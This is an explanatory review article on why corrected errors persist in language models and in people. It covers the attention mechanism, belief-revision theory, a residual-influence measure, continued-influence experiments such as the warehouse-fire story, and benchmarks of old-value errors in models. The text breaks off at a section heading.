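# Why corrected errors persist in language model reasoning and outputs

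## What a complete correction would have to do

A correction is any act meant to stop a person or a language model from using a false statement or repeating a bad behaviour. People who work with language models correct them constantly, but many of these corrections only partly work. The model acknowledges the mistake and can restate the corrected fact when asked, but then gives an answer that still relies on the error.

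Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case of this kind in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. A user asks an assistant to polish a memo for tomorrow's review. The assistant takes "review" to mean a board meeting and gives the memo a strategic framing and an optimistic tone. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting to work out why a rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds root causes and mitigation steps, but the memo still reads like a board presentation, with the failure described as a learning moment and the operational details left vague. They also describe a coding version, in which the assistant confirms the corrected requirement but keeps the function signature from the old one.

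It is less clear how often this happens. Lin and colleagues ran short dialogues with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which a later message settled an ambiguity in the first. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time and revised their output 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it less often (84.0%) than they revised (94.3%). The study therefore found that acknowledgement is a poor guide to revision, which is a weaker claim than that models habitually acknowledge corrections without acting on them. The test for revision was also lenient, since the memo above would presumably pass it, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models being tested.

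### Where an error can sit

An error can be in the model's context or in its weights. The context is the text a model can read while it answers, including earlier turns, documents and its own output. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that store what the model has learned. The board-meeting error was in the context, so a new conversation would not have included it. If a model has learned the wrong capital for a country from web pages, that error is in the weights and can appear in any conversation.

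A model draws on its context through a mechanism called attention. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key used for matching and a value that holds the content to pass on. To choose the next token, the model computes a third list, the query, compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. Suppose a user writes that a meeting is on Tuesday, and later writes "ignore that, it was wrong". The second message adds tokens with their own keys and values but leaves those of the first message unchanged, because the model computed them before the retraction arrived. The standard formula also gives every token the model can attend to a share above zero, so the model can give the retracted sentence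 very little weight but cannot exclude it completely.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, compare how a language model handles a retraction with a logical procedure that excludes the withdrawn premise and recomputes what follows from the rest. The language model has to suppress its use of tokens that are still in its context, and nothing guarantees that it reassesses anything. Its first answer also remains in the context, and the stored keys and values for that answer may carry information from the withdrawn statement. A user can open a new conversation and leave out the false statement, but then the user has removed it rather than the model.

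To change a model's weights, a training program shows the model a passage, measures how badly it predicted each next token, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Each weight helps predict many unrelated sentences, so there is no entry for a capital city that someone could look up and erase. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of text, adjusts the weights in the same way. Training on "The capital of France is Paris" makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is", and therefore makes "Berlin" less probable there. Whether the change affects answers about French embassies has to be tested. Training includes no step for finding the conclusions that the model learned along with the false sentence. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found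 that truthful retraining restored a fact but not the decisions based on it.

Neither the context nor the weights have an operation for deleting a statement. A correction adds more text or changes the weights further, with no guarantee that this will outweigh the error.

### The standard

Computer scientists once built programs with the missing operation. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a system that runs alongside a reasoning program and records what supports each conclusion. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. A statement can have several justifications, each a separate way of arriving at it. The system marks the statement "in" while at least one justification is valid and "out" when none is. When a justification fails, the system uses its records to find and re-examine whatever depended on it. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) later stated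 the underlying rule that a program should keep a belief that has lost a justification as long as an independent one remains, and abandon it when the last one fails.

For example, in a selection task from Park and colleagues, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B has priority. B's priority and high score both support choosing B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score.

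If the user in the example also withdraws B's score, nothing on record supports choosing B, and the model has to drop that conclusion. B could still be the right choice, because its score is now unknown and might be 10 or 2. The model should reply that the remaining information doesn't settle which option to choose. If the user had instead said "B scored 6", the answer would have been A.

A retraction withdraws a claim without putting anything in its place, whereas asserting the claim's negation adds a new claim. Doyle warned that "in" and "out" do not mean "true" and "false", because an "out" statement merely lacks supporting reasons, and its negation may lack them too.

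Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, treated the two acts as separate operations. Contraction removes a statement from a set of beliefs. Revision introduces a statement and keeps the set consistent. An equation named after the philosopher Isaac Levi links them. Write K for the set of beliefs, ÷ for contraction, + for plain addition and \* for revision, and it reads

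K \* p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

To come to accept p, a reasoner has to first stop accepting not-p and then add p. Someone who types a correction into a conversation only adds p, leaving the model to remove not-p.

Two requirements on contraction apply directly to models. The remaining beliefs must no longer imply the withdrawn statement, so deleting that statement is not enough if the others still entail it. Contraction must also remove as little as possible, leaving unrelated beliefs intact.

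Unlike Doyle's system, this theory keeps no record of supports. It selects which beliefs to give up by minimal change and by a ranking of how entrenched each belief is. Later versions separate beliefs held in their own right from those derived from them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) shows why that is useful. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. Both then learn that the party will not back it. Abe should still expect Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob should now expect her not to.

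Before the correction, Abe and Bob would have given the same answers about the party and about Smith. The overseer of a language model faces a similar problem. The overseer can learn from the model's answers what it will assert, but not which other assertions should be withdrawn when one turns out to be false. Researchers avoid this problem by building tasks, like the candidate selection, in which they specify which claims support which.

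Doyle showed that a program can record everything that supports each statement and still keep statements it should drop. From X + Y = 4 and X = 1, a program concludes that Y = 3. Later it loses its grounds for X = 1, but Y = 3 has since gained separate support, so the program derives X = 1 from Y = 3. If that separate support also fails, X = 1 and Y = 3 each depend on the other, and a program that only checked whether each had a justification would keep both. Doyle's system therefore required an argument for each statement that did not depend on the statement itself. Something similar could plausibly happen in a conversation. If a model draws a conclusion from a false statement and the user then withdraws the statement, the model may treat its earlier answer, which is still in the context, as evidence that the statement is true.

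Gärdenfors thought this standard asked too much, at least as an account of people. Keeping track of where one's beliefs came from is very demanding, he argued, and experiments indicate that people rarely do it and often keep beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited. Psychologists have documented a closely related "continued influence effect", in which retracted information still shapes people's inferences even when they remember the retraction. Doyle replied that a useful reasoning program need not resemble a human reasoner. Their dispute has limited bearing on how to judge corrections, because the standard concerns results, and a model that kept no records of where its beliefs came from would meet it by answering as though it had.

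### Measuring how much of the error is left

A correction can fail in two ways. Persistence is continuing to use the error, as when a model still concludes B after both supports have been withdrawn. Over-correction is rejecting a conclusion that other evidence still supports, as when the model drops B after only the priority has been withdrawn. Park and colleagues found that ten open-weight models answered correctly 93.1% of the time when a withdrawal should have changed the answer, but only 46.7% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same. A test that checks only for persistence would rate these models highly and miss their over-correction.

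For persistence it helps to have a number. Residual influence is the share of an error's effect that survives the correction:

residual influence = (corrected − never told) / (uncorrected − never told).

In an invented example, models that received a false statement and no correction rely on it in 80% of their answers, and models that also received a correction rely on it in 40%. Models that were never given the statement produce the same wrong answer 10% of the time, by guesswork or from some other source. The residual influence is (40 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 0.43. A value of 0 means that the correction returned the rate to what it would have been without the false statement, and 1 means that the correction had no effect. A negative value means that corrected models give the wrong answer less often than models that were never given the statement, which may indicate over-correction.

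The ratio is unstable when the error had little effect to begin with. If the rate is 0.15 with the error and 0.10 without it, a change of 0.02 in the corrected rate shifts the ratio by 0.4. An average can also hide opposite failures. If half the corrected cases come out at 0.20 and half at 0.00, the mean is 0.10 and the residual influence is zero, though neither half behaves like the models that never saw the statement.

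The never-told group should also be a matched control, meaning a model that has had the same treatment apart from the error. This matters most when the error is in the weights. Otherwise, the measured effect of the error will include damage caused by the treatment. Tian and Rizoiu trained some models only on true statements, and in one set of runs these models answered every direct question correctly but still failed most of the decisions they had to write out.

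The choice of question can also completely change the verdict on whether a correction worked. A direct question asks for the corrected fact. A downstream test asks for an inference, decision or action that depends on the fact without naming it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios that allow both. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The direct question is whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The downstream test is a request for a commuting plan for the week. A third prompt assumes the old fact is still true by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides daily.

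The best system that Chao and colleagues evaluated answered 55.2% of queries correctly across all three kinds, and they report that systems often retrieved the newer evidence but did not act on it. Nobody in these scenarios tells the assistant that the cycling has stopped, so the low score combines failures to notice a change with failures to apply it. An explicit correction should at least prevent the failures to notice. But an overseer who asked only the direct question would count a model as corrected even if it was still recommending the bicycle.

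Corrections act in different places. Psychologists have mostly studied bare retractions given to people. A user talking to a model can replace a value stated earlier, withdraw a premise, tell the model that it is wrong, or ask it to find and fix its own mistake. A developer can change one chosen fact through a small calculated adjustment to the model's weights, which researchers call knowledge editing, or retrain the model on true statements. Developers usually correct unwanted behaviour with human-feedback training, which pushes a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. A correction can also replace the false explanation of an event with the true one. An operator can remove the error from the documents and stored notes that a model will read again, which comes closest to real deletion, provided that somebody finds every copy.

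## What studies of retraction in people found

Psychologists usually study retraction with an invented news story. Participants read a series of short messages about an event. An early message gives a false cause for it, and a later one withdraws that cause. The participants then answer questions, some about details in the messages and some that require inference. The best-known story is about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in a 1988 experiment, and researchers have adapted it since.

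### The warehouse fire

The fire seems to have started with a short circuit near a storage closet. A police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, so the reader infers that somebody stored them carelessly and that they fed the fire. In a later message, the same investigator reports that the closet was empty. Readers then answer questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" These are downstream tests because a reader could answer them by citing the paint and gas, which neither question mentions.

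*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) reports Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's finding that participants who had read the retraction still gave answers that fitted the paint and gas more often than a control group that had never read about them. This happened whether the retraction repeated the withdrawn statement or only alluded to it. When asked directly, participants did recall that the statement was invalid.

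Readers drew new conclusions from the paint and gas even after they had seen the statement about them retracted. Johnson and Seifert tested 64 students, some of whom read the retraction immediately after the false message and others near the end of the story. Both groups relied on the error more than the control group did, and the early retraction worked no better than the late one. Failure to revise conclusions drawn before the retraction may be one reason people kept relying on the error, but it can't be the only one.

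*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) found that mentioning paint and gas cylinders had little influence on people's reasoning about a fire unless the materials could explain the fire. The study divided 61 students into three groups. Those who read that the materials were in the closet, with no retraction, made an average of 3.88 inferences consistent with them. Those who also read the retraction made 3.40, and the difference was not statistically significant. The third group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They made only 1.13 such inferences, although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold.

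With the third group as a rough baseline, the residual influence of the error after the retraction was (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or about 0.83. Yet 80% of the people who had read the retraction remembered it. The experimenters also asked everyone directly what was responsible for the fire. Only 13.1% of all participants, including those who had no reason to doubt the report, blamed the materials, whereas 64.5% referred to them somewhere in their answers without adding that they had not been there. An experimenter who asked only the direct question would have seen very little of the effect.

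### Giving the fire another cause

In the same 1993 paper, Johnson and Seifert gave some participants a replacement explanation, a correction that also gives the event's actual cause. After reading that the closet was empty, these participants read that gasoline-soaked rags had been found in suspicious circumstances. The experiment had 81 students in four groups, and the table shows the average number of responses of each kind per participant.

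| What participants read | Inferences that fit the stored materials | Inferences that fit arson | Direct references to the materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Materials, then a bare retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Materials, then a retraction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, materials never mentioned | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

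The bare retraction made almost no difference to inferences from the materials. Adding evidence of arson as a replacement explanation reduced these inferences most of the way to the level of the group that had never read about the materials. With that group as the baseline, the residual influence is about 0.92 after the bare retraction and 0.23 after the replacement explanation. The baseline suits the second figure better, because the people who read the bare retraction had no evidence of arson. More people recalled the retraction in the group that had only the bare retraction (95.2%) than in the group that also had the arson evidence (75.0%).

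The last column is less encouraging, because people who read the replacement explanation still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as people who read no retraction. They had mostly stopped using the materials to explain the fire, but still referred to them as though the materials had been there.

No group in this experiment read about both the materials and the arson without a retraction. The evidence of arson might therefore have drawn answers away from the paint and gas by itself, with little help from the retraction. An eye-movement study by Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, comes closer to separating the effect of a retraction from that of a new explanation. In it, 74 students read pairs of newspaper-style passages. The first passage gave a cause, for example that someone had lit a bushfire deliberately. The second either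 left that claim unchallenged, reported that lightning had started the fire without referring back to the claim, or repeated the claim, said the authorities had ruled it out, and then gave lightning as the cause.

Wong and colleagues scored reliance on the original cause from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with the new cause alone and 0.49 with the new cause and an explicit withdrawal. Most of the reduction came with the new cause. Everyone in the study had read the error before answering the questions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.49 the error produced. For example, one question asked whether the government should spend more on preventing arson, and many people would presumably agree with that anyway.

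In people, a replacement explanation is usually a better correction than a bare retraction, but it does not help in every experiment. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the warehouse story online. Among 78 people who typed their answers, both kinds of correction reduced references to the paint and gas, and the data could not show whether one worked better. Among another 75, who divided points between ready-made answers, the replacement explanation clearly reduced reliance on the error, while the bare retraction had no reliable effect. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, also cite experiments in which a replacement explanation made no difference, and they note that outside the laboratory there is often no credible alternative to offer. These findings may not hold for language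 models.

### How large the effect is

Johnson and Seifert published a fuller set of experiments in 1994 and named the phenomenon the continued influence effect. In the first experiment, people who had read the error and its retraction differed from people who had never read the error by 1.52 standard deviations (d = 1.52). Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated that experiment with a French translation and 44 participants, and found the effect again. They knew of no earlier successful direct replication. Neither comparison included a group that read the error without a retraction, so the results show that some influence remains but not how much the retraction removed.

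Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that retracted information keeps some influence, but their estimates of how much differ widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) put the influence that survives correction at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, and the effect of the corrections at 1.14 to 1.33. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only −0.05 for the remaining influence. That correlation was just statistically significant and corresponds to about 0.1 standard deviations.

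Some of the variation comes from how experimenters collect answers. In a larger pair of experiments from 2018, Connor Desai and Reimers gave people the same story and the same bare retraction but had them answer in different formats. The retraction did not measurably reduce references to the paint and gas among the 157 people who typed their answers, but it clearly reduced them among the 166 who divided points between options.

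How often people keep using a corrected error also depends on the story. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, presented the warehouse fire to 365 people as a series of tweets. Participants who read no correction referred to the error about 2.9 times as often as those who read a simple one. Of those who read the simple correction, 27% recalled it and still used the error at least once. In a second experiment, some participants read about the fire and others about a van that had crashed, supposedly because the driver was drunk. After a simple correction, 65% of those who read about the fire recalled the correction and still used the error, compared with 22% of those who read about the van. The groups had only about 20 people each, so these percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large. It suggests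 that the warehouse fire, which much of this research uses, may be unusually likely to make people keep using a corrected error.

A retraction alone usually reduces people's reliance on an error without eliminating it. Adding a replacement explanation tends to reduce that reliance further, but does not reliably eliminate it. The remaining reliance varies too much between studies to summarize with a single figure.

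### Why people go on using a retracted error

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, which are compatible with one another but make different predictions.

According to the retrieval account, people store both the error and its retraction. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, whereas remembering that there were no gas cylinders takes effort and sometimes fails. The error should then have more influence when it is familiar, and less when something helps people remember the retraction as they answer. Some evidence fits this account. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that a detailed warning about the effect, given in advance, reduced the error's influence but did not eliminate it. Buczel and colleagues report that repeating a retraction can also help, but only if people have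 met the error several times as well.

According to the model-updating account, the failure happens earlier, when people read the retraction. Readers build a mental model of what happened and what caused it. Removing the paint and gas leaves nothing in the model to explain the explosions and toxic fumes, and people may prefer a complete model with a false part to a correct but incomplete one. This account explains why the shop across the street had so little influence and why a replacement explanation helps. It also implies that a helpful fact will do more good while people are building or revising the model than afterwards.

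A 2018 result from Connor Desai and Reimers is hard to reconcile with this account. One group in their study first read about the paint and gas in the retraction itself, which stated that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty. These people had no chance to build a model around the error, yet they referred to it about as often as people who had read it as fact and then seen it withdrawn. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that people may search their memory for possible causes and recall one without its context. Laurent and colleagues object that the similar numbers could also mean the retraction had worked completely, if people tend to mention flammable materials anyway when asked about a fire. Connor Desai and Reimers thought this unlikely because they counted only answers that specifically blamed the paint and gas. A comparison with people who had read nothing about either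 would have settled the question, but the study did not include one.

Brain imaging evidence on the accounts is also mixed. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, describe one study that found distinctive brain activity while people read retractions but not while they answered questions, which supports updating. A follow-up pointed to retrieval instead. In their own experiments, they tried to make updating harder. People tend to divide experience into episodes, and a change of place often begins a new one, so a retraction read in a different room from the error should be harder to combine with it. In the first experiment, with 112 students in real rooms, changing rooms made no difference. In the second, with virtual rooms, participants who changed rooms relied on the error less, which is the opposite of what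 the updating account predicts.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, made the most direct test of the updating account so far. They had 435 people read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later stated that there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a reliable journalist or a blogger with a record of misleading claims. After each statement, participants answered nine questions about the situation, which measured their mental model of it before and after the retraction. Forty-five minutes later, they rated several statements, including one that the company should take responsibility.

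The experiment varied when people learned how credible the reporters were. Half the participants learned this just before reading each statement, and half learned it only after answering the questions about the statement. The updating account predicts that credibility will matter only for the first half, because only they knew it while building their mental model. The retrieval account predicts at least some effect for everyone, since all of them had the information long before the final test. Credibility had a clear effect on people who learned it early and no detectable effect on the others. Those who learned it early relied more on the error when a credible reporter had made the accusation, and less when a credible reporter had retracted it.

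This is good evidence that what happens while people read a retraction matters, but weaker evidence that the mental model explains everything. Among those who learned about credibility early, having a credible reporter make the retraction reduced reliance on the error by 0.32 on a standardized scale, but the mental model, as Hey and colleagues measured it, accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.32. The model people had formed before the retraction also still directly predicted their final answers, so they may have kept the old version alongside the new one instead of overwriting it. People who learned about credibility late may simply have forgotten it by the test. Hey and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not rule it out, and their check on whether participants found the reporters credible showed the descriptions again, so it didn't test what people remembered.

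Eye-movement data from Wong and colleagues bear on the same dispute. Relative to passage length, students spent more time on passages that changed the cause of an event and less on the incidental details around it, so they evidently noticed the correction. But reading time did not by itself predict how much they later relied on the error, and neither did working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information over short periods. If people relied on the error because they lacked the mental capacity to combine it with its retraction, those with more working memory should have relied on it less. Skilled readers did benefit more from corrections.

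The remaining explanation is that some people remember the retraction but don't believe it. O'Rear and Radvansky argued in 2020 that a failure to accept retractions contributes to the effect. According to Buczel and colleagues, Connor Desai and colleagues argued the same year that continuing to rely on the error can be rational if its source seems more reliable than the source of the retraction. The warehouse story gives readers some reason to doubt the retraction, because the investigator reports paint and gas, later reports an empty closet, and never explains the first report. A reader who still gives the first report some weight has not necessarily made a mistake, so an experimenter who counts every reference to the paint as an error will overstate how badly people reason.

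If people keep relying on an error because they doubt the retraction, they should rely on the error less when they have better reason to trust the retraction. The results of Hey and colleagues partly support this, but people who learned the sources' credibility late did not take it into account, though someone weighing the sources sensibly presumably would have. Buczel and colleagues measured belief directly and found that people who believed the error more strongly relied on it more. Contrary to earlier reports, the strength of their belief in the retraction did not predict their reliance on the error. The credibility of the retraction's source also made no difference, except among participants who had first done an exercise in resisting persuasion. Disbelief in the retraction probably explains part of the effect, but it is hard to say how much.

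### Explaining where the error came from

Connor Desai and Reimers's 2022 experiments tested whether explaining the original report makes a retraction more effective, since readers may doubt a retraction that leaves the report unexplained. Some participants read only that the report of flammable materials was false. Others also read that it had come from a genuine mistake or from a deliberate lie. Neither explanation worked better than the simple correction, for the fire or for the van crash.

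This counts against the disbelief account, at least in its simplest form, although an admission that somebody lied might also make readers suspicious of the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers think the result also fits badly with the retrieval and updating accounts, since a more detailed correction should be easier to absorb and remember. The updating account can perhaps be defended, because explaining why someone gave a false report doesn't explain what caused the fire, as a replacement explanation would. People who correct others could easily confuse these two kinds of explanation.

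### Impressions of people

The effect is less dependable when the error concerns a person's character. In *Did he or didn't he*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) had participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them neutral. In one experiment, with 301 participants, a statement claimed that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later statement retracted the claim. Participants then rated how likeable John was and answered questions that required inferences about him. The researchers ran three such experiments with different misdeeds. Participants were still influenced by the retracted claim in one experiment and discounted it completely in the other two.

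The updating account suggests that this is because a list of things John has done makes sense without the affair, so removing the affair leaves no gap. However, Mickelberg and colleagues had tried to create such a gap by adding that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist, and this did not produce the effect consistently. Other studies they describe did find lasting damage to reputations. A withdrawn allegation about a political candidate's donors continued to count against the candidate, but only among participants who supported the other party. A withdrawn psychiatric diagnosis also continued to affect how people judged a patient. In both cases the error may have fitted something participants already believed, which would make it harder to give up than an isolated claim about a stranger.

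### Whether a correction can make things worse

Researchers have worried that a correction might backfire and leave people relying on the error more than if nobody had corrected it. One proposed explanation is that correcting a claim usually means repeating it, which makes it feel familiar, and people are more inclined to believe familiar claims. If so, a good correction would avoid mentioning the error.

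Most of the evidence is against a familiarity backfire. In the study by Wong and colleagues, every student read stories of all three kinds, and students relied least on the original cause when the correction had restated it. They were also more likely to recall that such a story had changed, with an average score of 0.53 out of 1, against 0.32 for stories that gave only the new cause. Wong and colleagues think that putting the old claim next to the new one helps readers notice the conflict, and they cite reviews that also found little support for a familiarity backfire. Buczel and colleagues mention a report of a retraction that increased reliance on the error, but they also cite studies that call the finding into question. Backfire seems to be rare, and the more common problem is that a retraction doesn't reduce reliance on the error enough.

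These results concern people who had already encountered the error. In the 2018 experiment, people who first read about the paint and gas in the retraction itself later mentioned them about as often as everyone else. Restating an error may therefore be the right way to correct someone who believes it but a poor idea with someone who has never heard of it.

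## Replacing a value stated earlier in a conversation

The simplest way to correct a language model is to give it a new value for something it has already read. For example, a user writes that a meeting is on Tuesday and later writes that it has moved to Wednesday. Unlike a bare retraction, this supplies the right answer. But "Tuesday" is still in the context. If the model still answers "Tuesday" when asked for the day of the meeting, it has made an old-value error, which means giving an earlier value of something that the context has since updated.

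Psychologists call the human version of this problem proactive interference. Older material disrupts the recall of newer material, as when someone who has changed their password types the old one. Retroactive interference is the reverse. Researchers have adapted experiments on both to language models.

### How accuracy falls as old values accumulate

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and, some lines later, "visual art: Basquiat". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, with the categories mixed together. The models then had to report the latest value in every category.

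Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. Larger models declined more slowly, but a longer context window made no measurable difference. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values that the category had held shortly before its final value. With more updates, the wrong answers came from earlier in the stream, and eventually the models began to produce values that appeared nowhere in it. Wang and Sun contrast the models' continuing decline with studies of people, whose recall of the latest value stops getting worse beyond a certain amount of interference.

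A stream with more updates is also longer, and the length itself might cause errors. A control experiment kept the length fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when it had to report two categories, and right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Length can't explain that drop because it didn't change. But the number of old values competing with each answer didn't change either, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

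In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models streams of the same kind and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. Over the whole range, every model did better on the first value, whereas people in comparable experiments usually do worse on it.

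The gap between accuracy on first values and on latest values varied widely between models. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model's accuracy across all levels of interference, with a maximum score of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3. Of the errors on latest values, 56.1% were earlier values from the same category and 42.5% were answers that gave no value, so some of the low scores may have little to do with old values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favours early tokens because every later token can draw on them, but they did not test this inside any model.

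### One variable at a time

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), which classifies each wrong answer by its source. It also reports a simpler test in which one variable receives several values in turn, separated by unrelated lines, and the model has to give the current one. In 20-line prompts, Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, was right 91% of the time with two old values and 51% with eight. It made no errors on prompts of the same length with no overwritten values. This control is cleaner than the one in *Unable to Forget*, and it shows that the old values were the main cause of the errors, although longer prompts made their effect worse.

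Of the 333 wrong answers in this test, 331 were old values of the right variable. The other two were values of something else in the prompt.

Results differ on which old value a model is most likely to return. When there were two old values, all 54 of Qwen's old-value errors returned the more recent one, and when there were eight, 44% of its old-value errors returned the most recent. Chattaraj and Raj instead found that, with few updates, the wrong answers came mostly from the start of the stream. Their models had to track 46 categories at once, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

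The main part of CICM consists of 1,200 dialogues about preferences in food, music and learning. In one, the user says that visual material works best for learning, later switches to reading, and then mentions that visual was an earlier choice and is no longer current. In the final message, the user asks for the latest explicitly updated learning style and warns that later mentions are not updates, but Qwen answered "visual" instead of "reading".

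Across all 1,200 dialogues, Qwen gave an old value 589 times and the current value 471 times. These figures probably overstate the problem, because half the original dialogues included a late message in which the user was "still thinking about" the old value, which a reader could reasonably take as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues reworded the message to make clear that the old value was out of date, Qwen's rate of old-value answers in those dialogues fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 19.0% to zero.

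The format of an overseer's question can also hide these errors. On a different benchmark, Qwen was right about 70% of the time whether it answered freely or chose from a list. But old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it answered freely, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list.

### The new value is still there

Guo and colleagues found evidence that a model can still represent the current value when it answers with an old one. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the numbers inside a model. The probe used the model's final layer just before the answer to assign probabilities to 21 possible values. When Qwen was about to give an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 82.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3.2% to 6.4%.

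So the information was available, although a little harder to read than when the model answered correctly. But a probe can't show that the model uses the information. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight open-weight models in a different setting, dialogues where an assistant has to search a database for the user. After the user changed a requirement, a probe could read both the old and the new value at the places where the user had stated them. But just before the model wrote its search query, a probe did barely better than chance at telling which value was current.

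The results may differ because the final question in CICM names the variable, whereas a model about to write a search query has not yet reached the relevant field. When Dokme and Heck supplied the field's name, their probe identified its value 62% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

### The arithmetic of attention

If the new value is available, the model must be failing to select it. The way attention works suggests how this could happen. To turn its match scores for the earlier tokens into shares, a model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose there is one current value and k old values, and ignore the rest of the text. If the old values all have the same score and the current value's score is higher by d, then the current value's share of the attention is

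share = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−d)).

When all the scores are equal, d is 0, and one current value alongside four old ones gets a fifth of the attention. The old values together get the other four fifths, even though none of them scores higher than the current one. For the current value to get 90% of the attention against nine old values, 9 × e^(−d) must equal 1/9, so its lead, d, must be ln 81, or about 4.4. Against 81 old values, the same lead gives it only half.

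Each time the number of old values doubles, the current value needs an extra lead of ln 2 (about 0.7) to keep its share. If the lead doesn't grow, the share falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of old values, at least through the middle of its range. This resembles the decline in *Unable to Forget*, but the resemblance is only suggestive because the formula describes a single attention calculation and a real model combines many of them over many layers.

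The standard design doesn't guarantee that the latest value gets the highest attention score, even though it is closest to the question. Many models represent position by rotating the lists of numbers that attention compares, through angles that grow with position. The score then depends on distance through a sum of waves, so it can rise as well as fall as distance grows. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position from the question and the old value is five positions away, the current value gets about six times as much attention as the old one. If both move five positions further back, the old value gets about six times as much as the current one, although their order hasn't changed. Real models use many waves at once and can learn to prefer the latest value, but the example shows that they have to learn this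 preference.

### Testing whether attention causes the errors

Guo and colleagues call it attention drift when a model's attention favors old values over the current one. In Qwen, after adjusting for prompt length, the old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points larger when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In five models, an update drew attention towards the old value even when the final answer was right.

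To test for a cause, the researchers paired each of 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong with a matching prompt that it got right. In the matching prompt, the old values stayed in the same places but belonged to variables with different names, so they no longer competed with the current value. The researchers then copied one part of the computation at a time from the successful run into the failed one. For each part, they measured how much this reduced the difference between the two runs in the model's preference for the current value.

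Copying the internal states of the late layers restored 78.1% of the difference on average, while copying those of the early and middle layers restored none. Attention matches against numbers called keys, and copying the keys of the old values restored 49.2%. Copying the key of the current value made the answer worse. This is good evidence that Qwen's errors arise largely because the old values match the question too well, and that the answer forms late in the computation.

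Pythia-160M is small enough that the researchers could test all 144 of its attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run in each layer. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors in a new set of examples, compared with 8.7% when the same number of heads were removed at random from the same layers.

### Later text can undo an update

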